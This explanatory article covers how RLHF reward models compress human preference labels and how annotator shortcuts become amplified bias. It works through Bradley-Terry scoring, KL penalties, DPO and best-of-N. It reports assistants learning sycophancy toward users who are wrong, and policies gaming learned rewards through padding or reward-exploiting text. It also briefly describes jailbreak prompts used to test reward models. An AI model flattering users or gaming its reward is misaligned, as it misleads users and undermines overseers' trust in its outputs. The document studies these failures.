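# How reward models compress human preference labels, and how annotators' shortcuts become lasting bias in RLHF

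## From a human comparison to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which does not teach it which of two answers to a question is better. Nobody has written a formula for a good answer either, so RLHF relies on human judgments. Annotators, usually paid contractors, compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then give any answer a single score. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

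Each comparison records which answer the annotator preferred, but not why. An annotator who picks the longer answer because it looks thorough leaves the same kind of record as one who checked every claim. Researchers have therefore asked how far such shortcuts survive training, and whether assistants learn habits that few annotators would defend.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Answer A is one sentence: "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low." Answer B gives the temperature as 80 °C, but runs to four paragraphs that also explain vapour pressure, describe what happens to pasta at altitude, and add some tips for climbers. The annotator has a long queue of such pairs. She remembers that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains, so both answers look plausible to her, but she doesn't know the figure and doesn't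 look it up. She chooses B because it looks more thorough.

Another annotator might have chosen B for a better reason. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When the criteria conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. An annotator following the training instructions could notice the wrong temperature, weigh it against the cooking advice, and still choose B.

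Either way, the database stores the prompt, the two answers and the fact that B won. The format goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers stored the two clips and the choice, counted a tie as half a win for each clip, and threw out any pair the person could not compare. People took three to five seconds on average to answer.

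In some projects, annotators do more than choose between two answers. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, then reduced the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. The InstructGPT contractors also rated answers from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts. The reward model's loss function has no term for any of this extra information.

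### From labels to scores

The statistics came long before language models. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons, the kind of data that wine-tasters produce when they try brands of chardonnay two at a time, to borrow an example from Agresti (1992). Each item has a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

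P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

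In RLHF the score comes from a neural network. Ouyang and colleagues took a trained language model, removed the final layer that it uses to choose words, and trained the rest to read a prompt with its answer and output one number. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the recorded pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, and it grows as the order reverses.

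If the reward model starts out right about the Everest pair, scoring the short answer 1 and the long answer 0, it gives the long answer a 27% chance of winning. The annotator chose the long answer, so the loss is 1.31 (using natural logarithms). Training then raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's, each by the step size times the probability the model had given to the outcome that didn't happen, here 0.73. With a step size of one half, the long answer rises to 0.37 and the short one falls to 0.63, which raises the long answer's predicted chance of winning to 43%. If the model had already scored the long answer one point higher, that probability would have been only 0.27, and the scores would have moved less. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore change them more than labels that confirm them, whether the annotator is correcting the model or making a mistake.

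That calculation treats the two scores as if they could be adjusted independently. In a real reward model, all scores depend on shared weights, so the same update also raises the scores of other answers that resemble the long one. They might resemble it in length, practical tips or confident tone. One comparison can't show which of these features led to the preference, so the network has to learn this from the other pairs in the dataset.

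If many annotators judged the Everest pair and six in ten chose the long answer, the loss would be lowest when that answer scored 0.41 higher, the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The gap between two scores is therefore an estimate of the odds that annotators will pick one answer over the other. To allow for some human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This helps with slips and inattention, but much less with a shared rule of thumb, because annotators who use it err in the same direction and their errors don't cancel.

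The labels determine only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the alternatives. Developers therefore choose the zero point themselves. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted the scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero, and the InstructGPT team did the same with answers its annotators had written.

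The datasets grew fast in the early years. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for a simulated robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, which implies a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

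InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a side experiment, the team trained reward models on labels from some groups of annotators and tested them on others. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of annotators they had not seen. These results are good given how often the annotators disagreed, but the test only compares the models' predictions with more labels of the same kind. If most annotators favor long answers, a reward model that has learned to favor them too will score better on such a test than one that hasn't.

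### From scores to behaviour

In the second stage, developers take a language model that has already learned from human-written example answers and train it further against the reward model. The model being trained is called the policy. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model's scores replacing annotators' judgments. If the reward model learned from clicks like the one on the Everest pair, it will tend to score a long answer above a short one to the same question, and the policy will learn to produce more long answers.

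Left to itself, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a cost, the KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model:

R = r(answer) − β · log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

In this formula, π(answer) is the probability the policy now gives the answer, π₀(answer) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer ten times as likely as it was at the start gets a penalty of 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty is named after it.

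Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most trustworthy. The size of β varies between projects. In *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 study of answer length in RLHF, Singhal, Xu and colleagues used 0.04 as their normal setting and 0.12 as a strong one. The penalty measures distance from the starting model regardless of direction, so a policy that moves towards greater accuracy is penalised as much as one that moves equally far towards padding. It therefore limits how much a biased reward can change behaviour, but it does not target the bias specifically.

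Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers to a prompt, score them all and keep the top one. A larger N makes the result depend more on the reward model's scores, as a smaller β does in PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied both methods and found that too much optimization with either eventually reduces the quality that the reward model was meant to capture.

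Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the policy on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the logarithm of π/π₀ replacing the reward model's score. Annotators' shortcuts in the labels therefore reach the policy without first passing through a reward model.

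### Human comparisons beside newer signals

Textbooks still teach this pipeline as the standard one. The RLHF chapter of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes from comparison labels to Bradley-Terry reward models to PPO with a KL penalty before covering alternatives. One is AI feedback, in which a language model does the comparing, often guided by a rubric that people wrote. Another is automatic checking, in which a program runs tests on code or compares a calculated result with the known answer, so nobody has to state a preference.

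In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert assigns human preference to questions with no right answer to check, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. The line between preferences and checkable answers is not sharp, because developers also turn automatic checks into preference pairs. For example, they can ask a model to describe the ocean in lower case, ask again without that condition, and label the first answer as the winner once a few lines of code confirm that it is in lower case.

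Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. By his account, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and even a smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. Teams new to the work often skip human data because of the effort, and he expects AI feedback to take over more of the process.

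Changing the source of the labels affects some biases more than others. A test suite gives a long program and a short one the same result if both work, so its labels don't favor length. AI feedback may still favor length, because the judge is a language model that may have learned its preferences from earlier human comparisons. Programs also can't check answers to open-ended questions, where thoroughness and tone matter and annotators are most likely to fall back on a quick rule.

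### Two causes of one biased reward

When a reward model scores long answers too highly, the cause may be an annotator heuristic or a model shortcut. An annotator heuristic is a quick rule that a person uses instead of checking quality, like the one that led the annotator to choose the long Everest answer. A model shortcut is an easily detected feature that the reward model relies on because it correlated with being preferred in the data.

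Two teams of annotators could each judge a thousand pairs of answers and prefer the longer one 600 times, for different reasons. The first team skims and often picks the longer answer because it is longer. The second checks every claim, and the longer answers in its batch contain more correct and useful information. A reward model trained on either batch could learn the same preference for length, because a network can detect length far more easily than factual accuracy. Adding a paragraph of padding to an answer would then raise its score, although nobody on the second team would have preferred the padding.

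More time, clearer instructions and expert checking would improve the first team's labels but would do little for the second team, whose labels were already right. For the second team, the developers need more pairs in which the better answer is the same length or shorter.

A learned reward can be wrong even when the labels are perfect. In one set of tests, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judges with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true game score. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the learned reward captured only part of the true score. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to very long rallies.

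Researchers emphasise different causes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace assistants' tendency to agree with users who are wrong to the people who gave the feedback. If raters favour agreement, the learned reward will too. They even attribute any systematic tilt in a learned reward to the feedback. That inference is safe only if the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences faithfully, which it would not in the case of the second team's padded answers. Singhal and colleagues name reward models as the dominant source of length bias, but add that small length biases in the preference data easily sway them. On that account, the two causes combine. A slight preference for long answers among annotators makes length a useful predictor of which answer wins, and the reward model may then rely on length far more heavily than any annotator did.

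## What theory says a one-bit label leaves out

One of the two teams of annotators skimmed and the other checked every claim, yet both recorded 600 wins for the longer answer. A preference label has only two possible values, so it can't show how carefully the annotator chose. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label therefore holds at most one bit, and less if one answer was more likely to win. If A had a 90% chance of winning, the label adds 0.47 bits on average.

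A label carries even less information about quality. Suppose an annotator picks the better of two answers 73% of the time, roughly the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another. Each of her labels then carries about 0.16 bits about which answer is better. Recording which of eight reasons decided her choice would take up to three more bits.

### Reasons

Imagine a reward model with just two inputs, whether an answer is correct and how long it is, and a weight for each. Every training pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct one is always 100 words longer. It wins 77% of the time. In every pair, the gap between the two scores is the weight on correctness plus the weight on 100 words. That sum should be 1.2, but any way of splitting it fits the labels equally well. The splits differ only on pairs that the dataset doesn't contain:

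| Weight on correctness | Weight on 100 extra words | Chance that the correct answer wins when 100 words longer | Chance that it wins when 100 words shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 77% | 69% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 77% | 23% |

A million more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows, so statisticians call such weights non-identified. The training process, rather than the annotators' labels, determines which split a real network ends up with, depending on the network's starting point and how easily it detects each feature.

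A dataset could fix the weight on correctness with pairs of equally long answers, and the weight on length with pairs of correct answers that differ in length. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a measure of how well a dataset does this, called connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, the paper divides how much they disagree on the training pairs by how much they disagree on the answers that matter in use. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. In the example it is zero, because the top and bottom rows agree on every training pair but disagree elsewhere.

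If the correct answer were the shorter one in 10% of pairs instead of 50%, connectivity would be a fifth as large, assuming that correctness and length vary independently in the answers that matter. Pukdee and colleagues' upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity, so the bound would be five times as large, other things being equal.

They also tried the measure on real data, training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing them all on general instruction-following questions. Two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test questions, and models trained on them reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. A third dataset, SHP, had much higher connectivity and reached 78.4%, although its score gaps were smaller. The dataset that supplied the test questions did best, at 82.2%. However, there were only four datasets, and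 the safety dataset with lower connectivity did slightly better than the other. The test labels also came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

Varied pairs may still mislead if something unrecorded affects both the answers and which one is chosen. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this as a problem of causal inference and gives users' expertise as an example. Experts might ask questions that draw longer answers and also judge those answers differently. Length would then correlate with winning for a reason the dataset doesn't record.

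### Strength of preference

A label also omits how much the choice mattered. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer answer A by 0.1 units of benefit, and one third prefer B by 10. If they all reliably pick the answer they prefer, A wins at odds of 2 to 1, and its fitted reward is higher than B's by ln 2, or about 0.69. But averaged over all the annotators, B is better by 3.27 units.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that builds an assistant to advise on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

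Even when everyone agrees on which answer is better, one-bit labels can also fail to show how much that improvement matters compared with improvements on other prompts. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Nearly everybody would choose the better answer in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model gives the two improvements the same value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on such choices can always find the language model that its developer would like best. Training does involve trade-offs between prompts. When they followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

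In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how bad the result can get when annotators compare every pair, make no mistakes and share a single standard. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned in pretraining, and later training as choosing which strategy to use on which questions. The model can't distinguish every question from the others, so it must use one strategy for many of them. For any such model and any training algorithm, they construct a case in which the best achievable average benefit exceeds the model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

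This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often such cases occur. The strategies most vulnerable to it lose narrowly on most questions and gain a lot on a few. Stopping to recheck one's reasoning may be one of them, since it wastes time on easy questions. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro, in place of a human annotator, compare pairs of correct answers to 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. In a large majority of cases it preferred the direct answer to the longer one that backtracked, so the shortcut here favored shorter answers.

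### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but doesn't reach the reward model. It covers who the annotator was and which criterion she applied, and it can also cover whether she checked an answer or went by its length. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a well-known voting rule:

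BC(A) = the average, over all answers B, of P(A beats B)

The proof uses two totals for each answer, the sum of its predicted win rates against all the others and the sum of its actual win rates. When the loss is at its lowest, these totals must match, because if the predicted total were too low, raising the answer's score would reduce the loss. A higher score always gives a higher predicted total, so the scores put the answers in the same order as their actual totals.

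The theorem assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give each answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real datasets are finite, developers don't draw pairs uniformly, and a network can't adjust one answer's score without affecting others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), crediting Dai and Fleisig, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes while developers are still collecting labels. The Borda result is therefore best read as a description of the loss function's target.

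That aim can conflict with majority rule. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A > B > C, and two others rank them B > C > A. A beats each rival by three votes to two, a win rate of 60%. B wins 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B above A. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

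Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit when hidden context acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even if the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher average benefit. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

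The Borda count depends on where an answer ranks for each person, not on how far ahead it is, so it tends to underweight extreme benefits and harms. That hurts the students who need the grant, but it also stops a few people with very intense preferences from deciding the result for everyone.

The team then looked for hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

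The pooled labels still showed signs of the conflict. When the researchers trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the pooled data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves. Developers can therefore detect that annotators applied different standards, even without a record of which standard each one used.

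### More labels of the same kind

Larger datasets reduce random error but not the biases annotators share. Suppose 55% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers. With 100 comparisons, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured share and the true one) is about 5 percentage points, so the preference for length could easily be chance. With about 400, a 55% share is two standard errors from an even split. With a million, the standard error is 0.05 points, and the reward model can learn the bias almost exactly, scoring the longer answer about 0.2 higher.

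Careless mistakes are less of a problem. If annotators pick at random a tenth of the time, an answer that would have won 80% of its comparisons wins 77%. The score gap shrinks, but a reward model trained on enough comparisons will still rank the answers correctly. Adding annotators can also remove a length bias, but only if some favour long answers and others favour short ones to the same degree.

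Shapira and colleagues work this out for agreement with users who are wrong. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score, then look at pairs in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the log odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. If the choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when these log odds average above zero.

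A preference for agreement in most pairs is not enough to produce that result, because a few emphatic rejections of the worst agreeing answers can offset many slight preferences for agreement. Suppose annotators compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. Nine of the ten beat it 55% of the time, and each adds 0.2 to the total log-odds. The tenth wins only 1% of the time and adds −4.6. The average is −0.28, so the reward favours the correction.

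### Answers beyond the range that people compared

A small weight on length may do little harm when answers are similar in length, but it can outweigh correctness when one is much longer. If correctness has a weight of 1.0 and each extra 100 words has a weight of 0.2 (the same 55% preference as before), a correct answer beats a wrong one of equal length 73% of the time. When the wrong answer is 200 words longer, the correct one still scores 0.6 higher. At 500 extra words the scores are equal, and at 800 the wrong answer scores 0.6 higher.

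If the answers in each training pair differed in length by no more than 200 words, this reward model would always rank a correct answer above a wrong one, both on the training pairs and on held-out pairs from the same source. The problem would appear only when a policy, or a search through many samples, produced much longer answers.

Annotators might have lost patience with padding after 300 words, but they never compared responses that long. Their labels are equally consistent with a preference for length that keeps rising and one that levels off after 200 words. A network won't necessarily continue the trend in a straight line, but the labels wouldn't prevent it. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training recovers the annotators' true choice probabilities if the Bradley-Terry model fits and data is unlimited, but their guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs that occur in the data.

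### What many labels can recover together

Developers train on thousands of labels, which together can hold information that no single label does. Inconsistency among the labels can reveal strength of preference. If people waver more when two answers are closer in quality, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the win rate shows how large the gap is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many such comparisons based on a single set of preferences would recover all the gaps.

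Developers can also largely infer annotators' reasons from their choices across varied pairs. With a thousand pairs of correct answers that differ by 100 words, they could estimate the length weight of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.06, and ten thousand pairs would reduce that error to 0.02. They would then know how much length had influenced the choices, but somebody would still have to check the answers to find out whether the extra words justified the preference.

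This kind of recovery requires random errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect pooling to work when annotators understand the criterion the same way, have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions. On vaguer questions, a 75% win rate might reflect a weak preference, annotators with no real opinion, or the order in which the answers appeared. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish between these cases.

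Inconsistent choices would have helped in the example where two thirds of annotators slightly preferred A. If annotators had chosen as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the majority would have picked A only 52% of the time, and the minority would almost always have picked B. B would then have won 65% of all comparisons, and the reward would have correctly ranked B higher. But if the majority had preferred A by 2 units instead of 0.1, A would have won 59% of comparisons, even though B would still have been better by 2 units on average. A person can't choose B more than 100% of the time, so a preference of 10 units affects the win rate hardly more than a preference of 5.

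Gölz and colleagues derive a general limit from this ceiling. They measure benefits on a scale from 0 to 1, with a number k for how sharply choices respond to them. A small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one option and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a slight benefit from every option except that one. With the right group sizes, every option beats every other exactly half the time, and no method can pick out the minority's option. Yet its average benefit is higher than that of the others by a factor of

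(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5, a person with the strongest possible preference follows it 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. For standard RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at most the square of that factor, about 6.4. If the policy can move only a limited distance from its starting model, the worst case can grow exponentially with k.

The limit for all methods applies when each person makes only one comparison. Several comparisons from the same person would show which choices go together, but reward models are usually trained without information about who made each comparison. Suppose half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose by tossing a coin. Asking each person to pick the best of the three would distinguish the two cases, because nobody in the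 divided group would pick B, while a third of the people choosing at random would.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices, unlike pairwise choices, are enough to identify how preferences for different answers are correlated. The time people take to choose may also provide information. *ResponseRank* (2025) used it to recover strength of preference better than a plain Bradley-Terry model did.

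Developers who infer the strength of preferences from inconsistency in the labels also have to know how the two are related. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers mostly can't verify this. They consider a rule under which an answer's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total benefit. An answer worth 0.02 then beats one worth 0.01 two thirds of the time, and an answer worth 1.0 beats one worth 0.5 equally often, although the second gap is 50 times as large. Even repeated comparisons would not distinguish the two cases. Whitfill and Slocum add that datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model has to estimate the pair's win rate from other pairs that look similar.

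### When the Bradley-Terry model does not fit

Under the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If annotators choose A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1, the model predicts that they will choose A over C at 6 to 1. When a different quality decides each comparison, real choices can break this rule and even form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the rule holds if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are produced independently. Some ways of collecting data, such as editing a poor answer to make the preferred one, may violate this condition. This is a problem for developers because edited pairs are also a natural way to separate correctness from length.

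The same paper proves that when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training settles on the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to them, as measured by KL divergence over the pairs in the data. The researchers checked this in a simulation with 16 items and known preferences. When choices followed the model, the average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6. The learned scores approached their target in both cases, but in the second case the target was itself an approximation of the annotators' choices.

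For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better one. They argue that the Bradley-Terry model implies a logistic distribution for these amounts, but the actual distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. Scores trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than scores trained on choices alone. However, the payments were hypothetical, and the test favoured the model trained on payments.

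Misfit also weakens the prediction that a bias in the labels will reach the reward. Shapira and colleagues can still guarantee that it will if the bias is large compared with the model's average error. For example, when all the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a uniform 55% preference for agreement is guaranteed to reach the reward only if that error is below 1.8 percentage points. If the error is larger, the bias may well still reach the reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

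A mixture of careful and hurried judgments is enough to violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 70% of judgments depend only on correctness and 30% only on length, with longer answers preferred and ties split evenly. A long correct answer then beats a short wrong one every time and a short correct one 65% of the time.

No set of finite scores can reproduce all the win rates. With unlimited data and every pair equally common, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives the longer of two correct answers a 70% chance of winning. Annotators' occasional skimming raises that chance from 50% to 65%, and fitting a single score to two ways of judging adds the other five points.

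## What theory says optimisation does to a small bias

When 55% of annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model with enough data scores the longer one about 0.2 higher. A policy trained on that score may give long answers 55% of the time or nearly all the time, depending on how strongly training optimises for reward. Shapira and colleagues derived this relationship for an idealised version of RLHF. They study agreement with users who are wrong, but their theorems about optimisation apply to any feature of an answer, such as a bulleted list or a compliment.

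### The policy that training aims for

Shapira and colleagues write the weight of the KL penalty as 1/β, so their β is the inverse of the one in Stiennon's and Singhal's experiments. From here on, a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation pressure. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty is

π(answer) = π₀(answer) · e^(β · r(answer)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain, so the extra reward from the shift must equal the extra penalty. That holds for every pair of answers only if the logarithm of π/π₀ rises by β for each extra point of reward.

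Training therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer against the lower-scoring one by e^β for each point of difference between their scores. Two answers with the same score keep their relative odds, and an answer the starting model would never give still never appears.

### What a reward gap of 0.2 can do

Suppose answers with some feature score 0.2 higher on average than answers without it, and the two groups' scores are otherwise spread in the same way. Training then multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(0.2β). The table gives illustrative figures for how often the ideal policy would produce the feature, for three starting models.

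| Share of the starting model's answers with the feature | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |

In the top row, the policy matches the annotators' 55% at β = 1 and far exceeds it at β = 10, although the reward gap is the same. Singhal's normal penalty of 0.04 corresponds to β = 25, and the strong penalty of 0.12 to β of about 8. But projects scale their rewards differently, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so these settings don't correspond directly to the table's columns.

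Shapira and colleagues' first theorem gives the change for any starting model and any pattern of rewards:

change in the feature's share = Cov(feature, e^(β·r)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(β·r). For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

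where p is the starting share, m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) among answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average among the others. The feature spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is evenly split. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears if a model is confident in what it knows regardless of what the user believes. The bottom row of the table suggests that this protection is limited. A feature in 1% of answers is still rare at β = 10, but at β = 20 it appears in more than a third of them. The starting share has to be far below 1% for the feature to stay rare at β = 20.

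When pressure is weak, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is approximately β · p(1 − p) times the reward gap. The direction of the change then depends only on the sign of the average gap. With an even split and a gap of 0.2, the approximation gives a rise of 5 percentage points at β = 1, which is almost exactly right. At β = 10 it gives 50 points, but the true rise is 38.

This can happen even when annotators make no mistakes. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) assume a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, optimisation turns a 51% to 49% preference into a policy that always gives the majority's answer. With a penalty, the result also depends on how likely the starting model was to give each answer, so even at β = 1 the policy reproduces a 55% preference only if the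 starting model was evenly split.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, designed so that the ideal policy gives each answer as often as people prefer it. In tests on two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced their measure of the mismatch between the policy and people's preferences by about 29% and 41%. Matching preferences makes sense for questions of taste, but on a question of fact, a perfectly matched policy would endorse a false belief 55% of the time if 55% of annotators preferred the answer that endorsed it.

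### How close real training comes

The formula describes where training would end if it optimised perfectly, but a real run may stop far short of that. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, then at β = 10 the ideal policy's average score would be about ten standard deviations above the starting model's. A real run would stop long before that, or would produce strange answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The 88% in the table is therefore more plausible when scores vary little from answer to answer.

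A real network also can't set the probability of each answer separately. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and argues that when the penalty is weak and the network can't represent the ideal policy, training tends towards a few high-scoring outputs. If that also happens with learned rewards, a feature's final share could depend largely on whether those few outputs have it.

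DPO has no separate reward model, but its optimal policy is the same. Its loss on our evenly split example is lowest when the policy multiplies the odds of the feature by the same e^(0.2β), so leaving out the reward model doesn't remove the amplification.

### Best-of-N

Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples, called best-of-N, changes the answers in a similar way, and its formula needs no assumption about training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if no two samples tie for the top score, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than that answer. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The share of answers with a given feature changes by N times the covariance between that feature and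 U^(N−1).

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the effect of a 0.2 gap depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. If the feature were the only thing that affected the score, with ties broken at random, best-of-4 would raise the share of chosen answers with the feature from 50% to 94%. If the scores of answers with and without the feature each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-16 raises that share to about 59% and best-of-64 to about 62%. In this second case, drawing 64 samples has roughly the same effect as β = 2.4.

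### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

The theorems so far take the reward as given, but it depends on annotators' choices. The reward favours agreeing answers if annotators' log odds of choosing them over correcting ones are positive on average, and correcting answers if they are negative. Only these mixed pairs matter, because comparing two agreeing answers may show which is better written but can't change how agreeing answers as a group score relative to correcting ones.

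With unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap equals the log odds when both are averaged over the answers the starting model would give. A uniform 55% preference for agreement therefore produces the gap used in the table above.

The equality can fail when annotators' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the average log odds are 0.316, equivalent to a uniform 58% preference for agreement. Yet the best-fitting reward, which they found by numerical optimisation, scores agreeing answers 0.066 lower on average. They deliberately chose inconsistent win rates, so the case proves that a reversal is possible but isn't evidence that reversals are common.

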